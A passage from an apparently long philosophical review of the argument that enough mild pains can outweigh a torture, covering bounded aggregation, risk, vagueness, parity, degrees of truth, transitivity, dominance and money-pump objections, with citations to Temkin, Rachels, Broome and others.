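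The consent view gives the most natural explanation of why a second might matter. If a constant pain becomes unbearable after some time, shortening it may end it before the sufferer breaks. Vinding makes a related point that a 200°C object touching the skin for a split second may cause no suffering at all, so cutting the duration can change the experience as well as its length. The chain therefore can't always hold everything else equal. But the defender still has to say that the last second, in which the person breaks, outweighs the suffering of any number of people whose equally intense pain stopped one second short of breaking them.

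Bounded aggregation fails at another point. On a generous version, the total badness of equal pains can rise to a million times the badness of one, and longer pains are proportionally worse. By the second shortening there are ten billion victims and the total is almost at its ceiling. At the third, the number grows to 10¹⁵, but the ceiling falls because each pain is a second shorter. The view therefore implies that it is less bad for 10¹⁵ people to suffer for 9 minutes and 57 seconds than for 10¹⁰ people to suffer for 9 minutes and 58 seconds. A higher ceiling would delay this result by a few steps. Accepting the result would take a great deal of confidence in the end judgment.

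### When distant pains change the badness of nearby ones

A bounded view also makes the badness of a pain depend on unrelated pains. In the table, the first torture adds 5, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, while the first mild pain adds 2. So if two people are being tortured in a distant galaxy, preventing a torture here does less good than preventing the first mild pain. A higher ceiling would raise the number of distant tortures needed, but some number would always be enough. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* calls this "just about the least plausible result ever".

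A defender of the bounded view might put a ceiling only on the badness of mild pains. Vinding mentions a view on which the badness of mildly bad lives levels off while that of extremely bad lives keeps growing. This removes the absurd result about torture. But it also brings back the abrupt change that the bounded view was meant to avoid, because somewhere in the chain there must be pains without a ceiling, enough of which are worse than any number of slightly milder pains. The badness of a mild pain also still depends on distant pains, so a headache here matters less if enough aliens have headaches.

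Drawing on work by Jonathan Leighton, Vinding also suggests that each additional mild pain could add the same amount of badness when we compare mild pains with each other, but less and less when we compare them with something more intense. On this view, linear addition seems natural because we carry it over from comparisons within one intensity, where it is correct. A commenter on the follow-up essay similarly proposes that the thousandth dust speck could be just as bad as the first if the scale of value is nonlinear.

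In the table, *n* mild pains have a total badness of 4 × (1 − ½ⁿ). To carry out that proposal, we can convert each total *t* into a new score, −log₂(1 − *t*/4), so that *n* mild pains score exactly *n* and each one adds 1. But the new score grows without limit as *t* approaches the ceiling of 4, and a torture, at 5, has no finite score. The commenter acknowledges that the view ends up looking a lot more like one on which torture is infinitely bad.

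Rescaling resolves the complaint about numbers, but the objection also concerns choices. If two distant tortures make it better to relieve a mild pain here than to prevent a torture here, that is still true on any scale that preserves the ranking. The underlying drawback, which Smith notes in a footnote to *How to Model Lexical Priority*, is that diminishing badness requires us to value different people's wellbeing differently.

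Threshold views with a strong break avoid this objection. If pains below the threshold only break ties, each person can count the same whatever happens elsewhere.

### Tiny chances of torture

The same threshold views have more trouble with risk. Suppose a torture is worse than any number of mild pains, and an act would spare a great many people a mild pain but has some chance of causing a torture. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) thinks there are three natural policies for such cases, all of them bad.

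The first option is to refuse any chance of torture, however small. Since almost every act has some tiny chance of leading to torture, mild pains would then practically never affect what we should do. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it would be wrong to scratch an itchy nose if doing so raised your net odds of torture by one in a googolplex, and that the worst thing about stubbing a toe would be the remote chance that it leads to something agonizing.

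The second policy gives torture its special priority only when it is certain. Nothing is ever quite certain, so the priority would never apply.

The third view sets a limit, say a 1 percent chance of torture, below which sparing enough people a mild pain can justify the risk. Two independent acts might each have a 0.9 percent chance of causing a torture and each spare a vast number of people a mild pain. On this view, each act is right, whether or not anyone performs the other. But together they carry a risk of about 1.8 percent, which is over the limit, so the view implies that it is wrong to perform both. Huemer thinks that if each act is right regardless of the other, performing both shouldn't be wrong.

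A defender could apply the limit to whole series of acts. Huemer replies that if we must never knowingly punish the innocent, and the limit on risk for the whole series of trials is 1 percent, then even a system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of error per conviction exceeds that limit. Over a million convictions, the chance of at least one error is 99.995 percent. If only one's own acts count, the proof a juror should demand would depend on how many trials she had already sat on.

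Bentham's Bulldog turns the problem into a positive argument for the dust specks. Compare sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe with a chance of preventing one torture, where the chance is 1 in Rayo's number (a number far too large for anyone to write out). The toes seem more important. Now suppose that each of Rayo's number of galaxies faces the same choice. If what happens in one galaxy has no bearing on which option is better in another, it is better to spare the toes everywhere. But across all the galaxies, the other option would be expected to prevent one torture. So some number of stubbed toes is worse than a torture. (The chance that there is at least one torture to prevent is about 63 percent, but with ten times as many galaxies it would be above 99.99 percent.)

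In a comment on the first essay, Elliott Thornley gives a version that doesn't involve galaxies. Each of an enormous number of people can be given either a dust speck for certain or a tiny risk of torture. If the risk is small enough, each person is better off taking it, so it seems better to give all of them the risk.

Dagher finds this the most worrying argument against his view, and answers it by denying that the risk is better for each person. He would rather have a slightly worse dust speck for certain than an ordinary speck plus a 1 in Rayo's number chance of torture. Another commenter gives a reason to doubt this preference. Our chance of being tortured is never zero, because an intruder might break in tonight. The gamble Dagher rejects would raise that chance by far less than it varies from one evening to the next, and nobody would accept a worse speck to avoid that variation.

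Raph objects that a problem about risky choices can't show anything about which outcomes are worse. That would be a fair reply to Huemer's three policies, but not to the galaxies argument, which compares lotteries by how good they are and requires only that lotteries in separate galaxies don't affect one another's value.

The most developed reply comes from Smith, who builds on Lee-Stronach (2020), *Moral priorities under risk*. Smith's example weighs a death against headaches, but torture could replace the death. Smith lets headaches decide only between outcomes with the same number of deaths, without treating a death as infinitely bad. On its own, this rule would forbid a short drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, because the drive has a tiny chance of killing someone. So Smith also lets people disregard any outcome that is sufficiently unlikely. If the chance of a fatal accident is 1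 in 10 million and the cut-off is 1 in 5 million, the drive is permissible.

The cut-off causes a difficulty of its own. If one of 10 million identical pills is poisoned and the rest are painkillers, the chance of handing a friend the poisoned pill is below the cut-off, so it seems permissible to disregard that outcome. But the chance of handing over any *particular* pill is equally small, so someone who disregards every such outcome has nothing left to consider. Smith's solution is to disregard abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. A fatal crash on a short drive would be abnormal, while picking the poisoned pill is presumably no more abnormal than picking any other.

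If that is right, though, the reply doesn't apply to the galaxies. A fair lottery with one losing ticket in Rayo's number is like the pile of pills, so nobody could disregard the losing ticket, and the tiny chance of torture would again outweigh all the stubbed toes.

Risk is less of a problem for a bounded view, because torture has finite badness and a minute chance of it is only a minute bad. On this view, the stubbed toes in any one galaxy, considered alone, matter more than the minute chance of torture there. But across enough galaxies, the total badness of the stubbed toes reaches its ceiling while that of the tortures passes it, so the view denies that what is better in each galaxy is better in all of them together. The defence against risk therefore relies on letting distant pains affect how much nearby ones matter. Dagher himself gives the rival, additive view a probability of about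 0.4.

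## Is the argument only a version of the heap paradox?

A critic who says that some step in the chain is false, but can't say which, is responding as people do to the heap argument. Nobody concludes from that argument that a single grain is a heap, even though removing any one grain seems to make no difference. Perhaps the pain argument fails in the same way, and ethicists can leave it to people who study vague words.

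### The two arguments side by side

| | Heap argument | Pain argument |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A million grains make a heap. | One person suffers a torture. |
| Step | If some number of grains makes a heap, so does one grain fewer. | For any number of pains, some number of slightly milder pains is worse. |
| What joins the steps | If–then reasoning | Transitivity of "worse than" |
| End | One grain makes a heap. | Some number of mild pains is worse than the torture. |

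In both arguments the steps are plausible because they are small. Nobody would accept a heap argument that took away 999,999 grains at once.

Rachels objects that his steps make things worse, while the steps of a heap argument make no difference. Parfit made the same objection in defending his own argument about populations. He wrote that it would be a heap argument if it claimed only that each population is *not worse* than the one before, but it claims that each is better. He concluded that the objections to heap arguments are irrelevant.

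Temkin has a subtler objection. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows. Removing grains makes a pile less and less like a heap, so it is no surprise that we end with something that isn't one. But the outcomes in the pain argument are supposed to get worse and worse, so if the early ones are worse than the torture, it is very odd that the last one isn't. It would be like going through ever more agonizing pains and arriving at one that isn't agonizing.

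### A heap argument inside the pain argument

Thomas replies that the pain argument contains a heap argument anyway, which appears once we ask about intensities instead of outcomes. His examples are pleasures, and he calls the relevant property "super". For pain we can use the property from the heap argument without steps: an intensity is *outweighing* if some number of pains at that intensity is worse than the torture. The argument then runs:

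1. The first intensity below the torture is outweighing.
2. If an intensity in the chain is outweighing, so is the next one.
3. So the intensity of the mild pain is outweighing.

The first premise is the first trade-off. The second follows from the trade-off premise and transitivity. Suppose 50 pains at intensity 6.1 are worse than the torture. By the trade-off premise, some number of pains at 6.0, say 5,000, is worse than those 50. By transitivity, the 5,000 are worse than the torture, so 6.0 is also an outweighing intensity.

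In this version no step makes a difference, because if one intensity is outweighing, so is the next. The objections to heap arguments are therefore relevant even by Parfit's own test.

To show that the formal differences don't matter, Thomas also constructs a spectrum argument that fails only because of vagueness. Adapted to pain, it uses an invented relation: one pain *outdoes* another if it is agonizing for at least as long and has more total intensity, measured as intensity multiplied by time. Two years at intensity 10 have a total of 20. Four years at 9.9 have a total of 39.6, so they outdo the two years if 9.9 is still agonizing. We can keep doubling the time and easing the pain a little. Each pain seems to outdo the one before it, and "outdoes" is transitive, so a very long mild pain should outdo the two years at 10. But a pain that is never agonizing can't outdo one that is, however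 long it lasts.

This argument has every feature that Rachels, Parfit and Temkin mention. Its steps are supposed to make a difference, and the pains seem to outdo the original by more and more. Yet it only restates the heap argument about the word "agonizing". Thomas doesn't claim that "worse" means "outdoes", but the example shows that no objection based on form alone can rule out vagueness as the explanation.

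### A break with no definite place

One well-known account of what it would mean for the break in the chain to be vague comes from *supervaluationism*. On this theory, a vague word has many admissible sharpenings, which are ways of making it precise that fit how people use it. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise.

Suppose the chain goes from intensity 10 to intensity 1 in 90 steps of 0.1, and we could reasonably draw the line where pains stop being outweighing at any of the 20 steps between 7 and 5. Each way of drawing the line is a sharpening. A pain of intensity 7 is then outweighing on all 20 sharpenings, a pain of intensity 6 on ten of them, and a pain of intensity 5 on none.

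On every sharpening some step fails, so it is true that the chain has a false step. But each of the 20 doubtful steps fails on only one of the 20 sharpenings, so it is not true of any particular step that it fails. Thomas calls such steps *nearly true*. Here they are 95 percent true, and with steps of 0.01 they would be 99.5 percent true, which fits the fact that smaller steps seem more plausible.

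This explains why the argument is persuasive, since a nearly true claim is easy to mistake for a true one. The mistake is harmless when there are only a few premises, because the conclusion of a valid argument falls short of full truth by at most the sum of the amounts by which its premises fall short. If three premises are each 95 percent true, the conclusion is at least 85 percent true, but with twenty such premises it can be completely false.

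Thomas also has an answer to Temkin. The outcomes in the chain do move in one direction, because the number of sharpenings on which they are worse than the torture falls from 20 to 0. Temkin can insist that each outcome is worse than the last, but the vagueness view tries to explain away that intuition.

Mozaffar Qizilbash had already proposed vagueness in 2005, and Knapp (2007), in *Trading Quality for Quantity*, applied the idea directly to Temkin's series. Knapp begins with the ordinary practice of drawing a line. Someone might give up some contentment to produce work that still matters fifty years after her death, but not so much that her life becomes unhappy. A loss of contentment that is acceptable within a happy life can be unacceptable when the same loss would make the life unhappy. Similarly, longer duration can make up for lower intensity when both pains are torture, but not when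 one is torture and the other is a hangnail.

"Torture" has no sharp lower limit, however, so some neighbouring pains in the series are both borderline cases. Knapp argues that it is then borderline whether the step between them crosses the line, so we can neither assert nor deny that the longer, milder pain is worse. He suggests that we rightly refuse to say that so slight a change takes us from torture to something else, but then mistakenly conclude that it doesn't. He argues that this diagnosis works on each of the main theories of vagueness, including the *epistemic* view, on which there is a sharp line that we can never locate.

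### Does vagueness make the break easier to accept?

If the threshold is vague, the critic no longer has to say why the line is at 6.0 and not at 6.1, and she can explain why every step looks right. But she still believes that the chain breaks, so she still faces the main objection to thresholds, that a slight relief can't matter more than any number of extra victims.

In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer argues that vagueness can blur the place where badness is hypersensitive to intensity, but doesn't make hypersensitivity more believable. Pummer compares this to a case in which a hundred possible worlds are exactly alike in all their natural features, but 99 are very good and one isn't good at all. That is absurd, and it would be no less absurd if it were indeterminate which world wasn't good.

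Pummer also builds an argument about sand that matches the pain argument as closely as possible. It starts with a cone-shaped pile of ten billion grains. A slightly flatter pile with enough extra grains is supposedly "heapier", and an even flatter pile with even more grains is heapier still. By transitivity, enough grains spread out in a thin, flat layer are heapier than the cone. Pummer doubts that the steps are very compelling, but grants them for the sake of comparison.

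A step can fail in the sand case without dramatic consequences. Adding a vast number of grains to a nearly flat layer hardly makes it heapier, so a slight flattening has little to offset. But adding a vast number of victims makes an outcome vastly worse, so a failed step there would mean that a slight relief offsets an enormous amount of suffering.

The two cases also differ in what is left to find out. Once we know how many grains there are and how they lie, "heap" and "not a heap" are just two descriptions of the same thing. But Pummer thinks that as an anaesthetic slowly takes effect, there either is or isn't something it is like to be the patient at each moment, even though it may be hard to say when she stops being conscious. He thinks the difference between a better and a worse outcome is also real, not a choice of words. So the heap argument and the pain argument may need different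 answers even if they have the same structure.

Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, supports this with a test. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness and we have to classify him as bald or not bald, we may as well toss a coin. But if we had to decide whether a million people in agony is worse than a thousand people in slightly more intense agony, a coin toss would not settle the question.

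The test works best against someone who thinks that vagueness is only a matter of how we use words. On the epistemic view, a coin toss wouldn't settle whether Herbert is bald either, since there is a fact that we can't discover. Thomas points out that moral vagueness seems commonplace, whatever its source. For example, the question of how many lies make someone a dishonest person has no exact answer, and few people find this troubling.

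Thomas takes the heap argument about "outweighing" as strong evidence that "worse than" is vague, though he admits that the inference may not be conclusive. Broome argues against the vagueness view with the example of a row of coins. Each coin is slightly heavier than the next, but by too little for the best scales to detect, while the first and last coins differ detectably. The first coin is above the average weight and the last one isn't. Since neighbouring coins are indistinguishable, it seems plausible that if one coin is above the average, so is the next.

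A heap argument can arise from a sharp line that we can't find. If 101 coins run from 10 grams down to 9.9 in steps of a milligram, their average weight is 9.95 grams. The 50th coin, at 9.951 grams, is above the average, and the 51st is exactly on it. An argument that moves from each coin to the next has the form of a heap argument, but "above the average weight" is sharp. Broome thinks the pain chain is like this, with a sharp asymptote in place of the average.

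He is right that a heap argument doesn't prove vagueness. But the coins stop being puzzling once we remember how averages work, and nothing important depends on a milligram. A sharp break in the pain chain is still puzzling after we have understood it, at least if each victim counts independently, because the break then gives unlimited weight to a slight difference. The critic has to defend that weight whether the break is vague or sharp.

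### Neighbours that are on a par

So far the critics have assumed that any outcome is better than, worse than or exactly as bad as any other. Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being *on a par*. Suppose that neither of two New York neighbourhoods, Soho and the Upper West Side, seems a better place to live. They aren't equally good, because then one more coffee bar on the Upper West Side would make it better than Soho, and it doesn't. Yet we can compare them, unlike things that have nothing in common.

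Chang proposes that outcomes in some zone of the chain are on a par with their predecessors. Suppose a thousand people suffer at intensity 100. A thousand people at 99 would be less bad, but extra victims can make up for the difference. If 1,500 people at 99 were exactly as bad, then 1,501 would be worse, and the chain would continue. But if the 1,500 are on a par with the original thousand, one more victim doesn't have to change that, and the chain stops. Chang thinks a great advantage of this proposal is that it keeps the intuition that a large increase in quantity can compensate for a small loss of intensity.

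However, this response keeps less of the intuition than it seems to. It requires the two outcomes to remain on a par no matter how many victims the defender adds, so it also denies the trade-off premise.

A single pair on a par is also not enough to save the end judgment, so the critic needs at least two. Toby Handfield proved this, and Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) cite the result in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. Suppose only outcomes 40 and 41 are on a par and every other outcome is worse than its predecessor. Then 41 is less bad than the last outcome, which by the end judgment is less bad than the torture, which is less bad than 40. By transitivity 41 is less bad than 40, so they aren't on a par.

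Thomas raises a different problem for parity. If two outcomes are on a par, we should feel torn between them, as we do with the neighbourhoods. But at each step in the chain, nearly everyone thinks the later outcome is worse, and nobody thinks the earlier one is. Parity doesn't explain this, so Thomas suggests combining it with vagueness. Some neighbouring outcomes may then be on a par although it is nearly true at every step that the later one is worse.

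### Almost worse

Hájek and Rabinowicz offer another explanation, that incommensurability comes in degrees. They call two things incommensurable when neither is better than the other and the two aren't equally good. For example, perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. Einstein is somewhat easier to compare with Schumann, and he was clearly a greater genius than the Salieri of the film *Amadeus*, who is a mediocre composer.

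On their account, one outcome is worse than another if every permissible ranking places it lower. If nearly every permissible ranking does, the outcome is only *almost worse*, and we may easily mistake it for worse. Their smallest example has three permissible rankings of four outcomes. In the case of pain, outcome 1 would be the torture and outcome 4 the mild pains of a huge crowd.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B | Ranking C |
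|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Least bad | 4 | 3 | 2 |

At each step from 1 to 4, two of the three rankings make the next outcome worse. But all three make 1, the torture, worse than 4, the mild pains. So a series of steps that are almost worse can end with something less bad. This majority is weak, but it grows with the length of the chain. With the 9,001 outcomes of the water chain and 9,000 rankings built on the same pattern, 8,999 of the rankings would make the next outcome worse at each step.

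The rankings disagree because they put the threshold in different places. A puts it between 3 and 4, B between 2 and 3, and C between 1 and 2. Each ranking must have a threshold somewhere, for the same reason that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's chain must contain a weak break. So all the permissible views hold that a slight relief can outweigh any number of extra victims, and they differ only about where this happens.

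The same table would fit the vagueness view if we read its columns as sharpenings of "worse than". Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that this account is possible. They prefer their own because they think reasonable people may weigh intensity against numbers differently, even when nothing is vague.

Broome argues that incommensurability plays no part in any of this. If one outcome is only almost worse than its predecessor, the defender can repair the chain by making the pain a little more intense, or by adding victims, until the outcome is outright worse. Rabinowicz later answered that the incommensurability may be *persistent*, remaining however many victims we add. But Broome points out that this can happen only where the boundary of the outcomes worse than the torture levels off at an asymptote, and an asymptote stops the chain by itself, even if we can compare every pair of outcomes precisely.

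That seems right as an account of why the conclusion would be false. Hájek and Rabinowicz also want to explain why the false steps look true, and an asymptote alone doesn't explain that. Broome thinks no further explanation is needed, because the steps should stop appealing to us once we notice that an asymptote is possible. Someone who still finds them appealing after reading Broome can use "almost worse" to explain the error, but not as a reason to think there is one.

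### Degrees of truth

Many-valued logic also allows a step to be nearly true. In *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, Knutsson (2021) allows sentences to have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, without assuming that vagueness is the reason. The claim that one outcome is worse than another might be true to degree 0.99. The literature contains many accounts of what transitivity then requires. Three of them set different lower limits on how true "A is worse than C" must be, given the degrees of truth of "A is worse than B" and "B is worse than C".

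The table shows what each rule guarantees about the two ends of a chain if every step is true to degree 0.99.

| Rule for combining two steps | After 2 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lower degree | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Multiply the degrees | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Add the degrees and subtract 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first rule implies that the mild pains are almost certainly worse than the torture, however long the chain is. Under the last rule, the conclusion can be completely false even if each of a hundred steps is almost completely true.

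Knutsson shows that the choice of rule also affects the argument that superiority between the ends of a chain implies superiority between some pair of neighbours. If it is completely true that torture is weakly worse than a mild headache, then, with a suitable assumption of completeness, both multiplying and taking the lower degree imply that some pain in the sequence is weakly worse than the next. The adding rule in general doesn't. If the original claim is true only to a high degree below 1, taking the lower degree still guarantees that the corresponding claim about some pair of neighbours is true to the same high degree, but multiplying doesn't.

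The strict rules give odd results in other cases. Suppose it is true to degree 0.25 that 100 headaches are worse than 100 toothaches, and to the same degree that 100 toothaches are worse than 101 headaches. Taking the lower degree makes it at least 0.25 true that 100 headaches are worse than 101, which is surely completely false. Multiplying the degrees gives a minimum of 1/16, which is still too high. Adding them and subtracting 1 gives −0.5, so that rule sets no minimum above zero.

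The adding rule agrees with ordinary transitivity whenever the steps are completely true, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The critic can make the conclusion completely false only if the steps' shortfalls from full truth add up to at least 1. In a chain of 9,000 steps, an average shortfall of about 0.0001 is enough, which nobody could be expected to notice. In a chain of twenty steps that sufferers can feel, the average has to be at least 0.05. A reader who has considered all twenty steps and doubts none of them can't reject the conclusion on these grounds.

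## Can the steps be joined? The case for and against transitivity

A reader who accepts every step but can't believe that the hangnails are worse than the torture can question only transitivity, the principle that joins the steps. Rachels rejects transitivity so that he can keep both the steps and the judgment that the torture is worse, and Temkin takes that option very seriously.

In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) reports asking thousands of people two questions. The first is which would be better for you or someone you love: a certain pain, or a slightly milder pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. He doesn't say how intense the pain is or how long it lasts, and he estimates that more than 95 percent choose the shorter pain. The second is which of two very long lives would be better. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which a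 pill then wipes from memory. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. More than 95 percent choose the extra bite, however long the lives last.

These are a lecturer's estimates from shows of hands, but few people will doubt them. Their bearing on the first question is less clear. Temkin thinks he can leave out the intensity and the duration because the answer holds for every pain. But someone who hears the question probably imagines a familiar pain, such as a bad headache that lasts for an afternoon, and her answer may not apply to a thousand years of torture.

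The two answers and transitivity can't all be true. Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails. He now thinks this was too strong, and claims only that at least one of the premises must be rejected. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who lets one drop and then can't bear to lose it.

### Why the two ends might be judged differently

Temkin contrasts two accounts of value to explain how transitivity could fail. On the *Internal Aspects View*, how good an outcome is depends only on what it contains. Each outcome then has a degree of goodness that we can represent by a number, and "better than" is transitive because "is a higher number than" is transitive. On the *Essentially Comparative View*, the factors that matter, or how much they matter, can depend on what we are comparing the outcome with.

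Temkin thinks people judge pains in the second way. When they compare neighbours in the chain, they roughly multiply intensity by duration, so the longer pain comes out worse. When they compare the torture with the mosquito bites, they instead ask what each pain would do to a life, and the torture ruins two years while the extra bite hardly matters. If each method is right for the comparisons people use it for, each outcome can be worse than the one before it although the last is less bad than the first.

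His best independent evidence comes from population ethics. In one example, ten billion people at a welfare level of 1,000 can settle another planet. Under the first plan, their welfare rises to 1,100 and ten billion settlers live at 800. Under the second, their welfare falls to 800 and ten billion different settlers live at 1,100. Both plans have the same number of people at each level, but many would prefer the first. It is better for the people who exist anyway, and it doesn't harm the settlers, who would otherwise never exist. If the settlers would be the same people under both plans, the preference disappears. So the first plan's advantage seems to depend on who exists in the alternative.

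The example makes comparison-dependent value believable because some people exist in only one of the outcomes, but it gives little support for the idea in the case of pain. In Temkin's chain the same person exists in every outcome, and nothing similar explains why duration should count for so much in one comparison and so little in another.

In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield argues that comparison-dependent value need not make "better than" intransitive. Suppose a meal's value depends partly on what else is on the menu. Each meal can still have a definite value on any one menu, and "better than, on this menu" is then transitive. Likewise, torture could be less bad than its neighbour when those are the only two options, but worse than its neighbour when the mosquito bites are also available. A circle appears only if we combine verdicts from different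 sets of options. Temkin can answer that his questions are about pairs, and that the verdicts on pairs do form a circle. But those verdicts then don't settle which outcome is worst when all of them are available.

### "Worse than" and "taller than"

Many people think that "worse than" must be transitive, just as "taller than" must be. Temkin attributes to Broome the view that transitivity follows from the meaning of the words. This view is correct if "worse" means "bad to a higher degree", because degrees are ordered.

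Temkin allows his opponents to use that meaning but defines another. In his sense, one outcome is better than a second if, from an impartial point of view and considering everything relevant to comparing them, there is most reason to rank the first above the second. This definition doesn't refer to degrees, so he thinks only the nature of the reasons can determine whether the relation is transitive.

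A relation based on reasons can be cyclic. Suppose we call one outcome worse than another if it is worse in more respects, and three outcomes compare as follows.

| Outcome | Intensity | Duration | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | highest | middle | fewest |
| Q | middle | shortest | most |
| R | lowest | longest | middle |

P is worse than Q in intensity and duration, Q is worse than R in intensity and number of victims, and R is worse than P in duration and number of victims, so counting respects produces a circle. This circle doesn't require the Essentially Comparative View, because the outcomes' features are the same in every comparison, though Temkin still ties intransitivity to that view in a reply to Ingmar Persson. Counting respects is a poor way to judge pain, since it ignores how large the differences are. But the example shows that a circle of verdicts involves no contradiction,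 so the meaning of words alone can't settle the dispute.

### Combining the pains

Michael Huemer's dominance argument is about several pains occurring together. Bentham's Bulldog states the principle behind it: if A is better than B, and C is better than D, and none of them affects the others, then A and C together are better than B and D together.

Suppose we divide Rachels's 26 pains into two groups of thirteen, with the odd-numbered pains (A, C, E, ..., Y) in one and the even-numbered pains (B, D, F, ..., Z) in the other. Each pain goes to a different person in a different galaxy.

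- Match A with B, C with D, and so on up to Y with Z. In every pair the even-numbered pain is worse, so the even group is worse.
- Now match B with C, D with E, and so on up to X with Y, and match Z with A. In every pair the odd-numbered pain is worse, so the odd group is worse.

The two groups can't each be worse than the other. Even Temkin, in *Reply to Horta*, agrees that two outcomes can't each be better than the other, so he has to reject the principle or one of the comparisons.

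*Mereological Dominance and the Logic of Better-Than* (Goodrich 2016) concludes that people who reject transitivity have a plausible reply to Huemer. One possible reply is that the way the pains are matched in pairs is arbitrary. On the Essentially Comparative View, a verdict on two pains by themselves needn't hold when they are parts of larger groups. The dominance principle might apply only when something real connects the two pains in a pair, for example when the same person could suffer either one.

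That reply is consistent, but it has a drawback. Suppose thirteen people will each suffer one pain, either from the odd group (A, C, E and so on to Y) or from the even group (B, D, F and so on to Z). If the first person gets either A or B, the second either C or D, and so on, the even group is worse for everybody. If we redistribute the odd group so that the first person gets either C or B, the second either E or D, and so on, with the last getting either A or Z, the odd group is worse for everybody. So which group is worse would depend on which stranger has which pain.

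Temkin gives his own reason to distrust such principles. He imagines a world that begins with one person and each day adds twice as many new people as there are already. Everyone spends their first day in Hell and then eternity in Heaven. In a second world, everyone spends their first day in Heaven and then eternity in Hell. On any given day, at least two thirds of the people in the first world are in Hell, so the second world seems better on each day. But every person is far better off in the first. Two principles that look obvious, one comparing the worlds at each time and the other comparing them for each person, therefore conflict.

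But the conflict arises only if time goes on forever. If both worlds end after four days, 18 of the 27 people have known only Hell in the first world and only Heaven in the second. The first world is then no longer better for everyone, and the two principles agree. The thirteen pairs of pains involve no infinities, so Temkin's example gives little reason to doubt dominance in their case.

### Paying for torture

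The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Let T be two years of torture, M a much longer spell of moderate pain, and H an immensely long time with a hangnail. Suppose someone prefers T to M, M to H, and H to T. She is due to suffer T, and a dealer offers her three trades. She pays a cent to swap T for H, another to swap H for M, and a third to swap M for T. She is then due to suffer T again and is three cents poorer, and a thousand rounds of these trades would lose her $30.

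Rachels replies that no sensible person would do this, because it would be throwing money away. The objection assumes that a rational agent always acts on a preference for what is better, and he thinks anyone who rejects transitivity should reject that assumption too. Temkin similarly says the pump shows only that it would be irrational to keep such preferences and act on them repeatedly.

Foresight also stops the pump. If she knows that these three offers are coming, she can predict that she would accept the third. Accepting the second would therefore lead back to the torture, so she refuses it and keeps the hangnail, having paid one cent. But Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another pump that foresight can't stop, because the dealer keeps making offers after a refusal.

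Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, has a simpler one. The woman is again due to suffer T and knows that she will get these offers in order:

1. She may pay a cent to keep T, and the offers end.
2. If she refuses, she may swap T for M at no charge, and the offers end.
3. If she refuses again, she may swap T for H at no charge.

She reasons backwards. At the third offer she would choose H over T, so the second offer is in effect a choice between M and H, and she would choose M. The first offer is therefore a choice between T minus a cent and M, and she prefers T even at that price. She pays a cent to be tortured, when she could have kept the torture for nothing or had the hangnail by waiting for the third offer. The method works for circles of any length. With Rachels's 26 pains it takes 26 offers, and she pays at the first.

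She could escape by resolving in advance to refuse the first two offers and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson objects that when the second offer arrives, she prefers M to H, and the plan is only an earlier decision. If making the plan changes her preferences, she has escaped by giving up the circular ones. If she keeps to it because she hates being exploited, she is worrying about an opportunity that has already gone.

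Someone who accepts the Essentially Comparative View can reply that torture as an alternative to middling pain is a different option from torture as an alternative to a hangnail. Gustafsson considers a similar case, in which a man prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His reason for the last preference is that refusing to go mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences are not circular, because staying at home as a coward is a different option from staying at home when the alternative is Rome. Gustafsson allows this kind of distinction only where it is rational to care about the difference, as it is with cowardice.

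There doesn't seem to be anything like the cowardice in the case of pain. Two years of torture hurt just as much whichever alternative the victim turned down. Temkin would have to say that the alternative itself matters, which his critics find hard to believe.

Money pumps test preferences, whereas the pain argument is about which outcomes are worse. The two are closely connected if Temkin's own definition is right, because anyone who ranks outcomes as the reasons require will then have circular preferences.

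### Choosing from a circle

Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, raises a problem that involves a single choice and no payments. He lists twelve pains, from a month of excruciating torture, through food poisoning, flu and migraine, to many years of a mosquito bite. Each seems worse than the one before, yet the first seems worse than the last. Someone choosing freely from the list therefore finds that every option seems worse than some other option. If all the options are equally flawed, she may as well pick at random, and she might pick the torture. But the main reason for giving up transitivity was that the torture is so awful.

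People who reject transitivity therefore need a theory of choice, and Handfield thinks Rachels and Temkin haven't supplied one. An aversion to going broke doesn't help them choose when every option is free.

Some rules do better than choosing at random, though. Gustafsson discusses one that excludes an option if another option is better than it and better than everything the excluded option is better than. Suppose that, of any two of Rachels's pains, the shorter, more intense one is better if they are at most five letters apart, and the milder one is better otherwise. Then A, the year of agony, is better than only B to F, and Z is better than everything from A to T, so the rule excludes A. It excludes B to O for the same reason and allows P to Z. So someone with circular judgments can avoid agony in a principled way. But Gustafsson shows that if she applies the rule afresh at each offer,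 she can still lose money in the three-trade pump.

Handfield would rather keep transitivity and give up the trade-off premise. He finds that premise the least certain because it makes a claim about every neighbouring pair in the list, whereas the end judgment compares only two things. He also weakens the end judgment so that it covers only a fixed number of years with a mosquito bite, rather than any amount of mild pain, being better than a month of torture. Doubts about unimaginable numbers then have less force.

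He suggests replacing the failed trade-offs with two or more points at which neighbours are incommensurable. His imaginary subject accepts most trades along the list but hesitates between, say, years of flu and many more years of migraine, even when a small bonus is added to one of them. The subject follows a rule, defended by the economist Michael Mandler, of keeping what you have unless the alternative is definitely better. The rule prevents him from ending up with something worse than he started with, which could happen if he swapped freely between options he couldn't rank.

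### Mixing pleasure and pain

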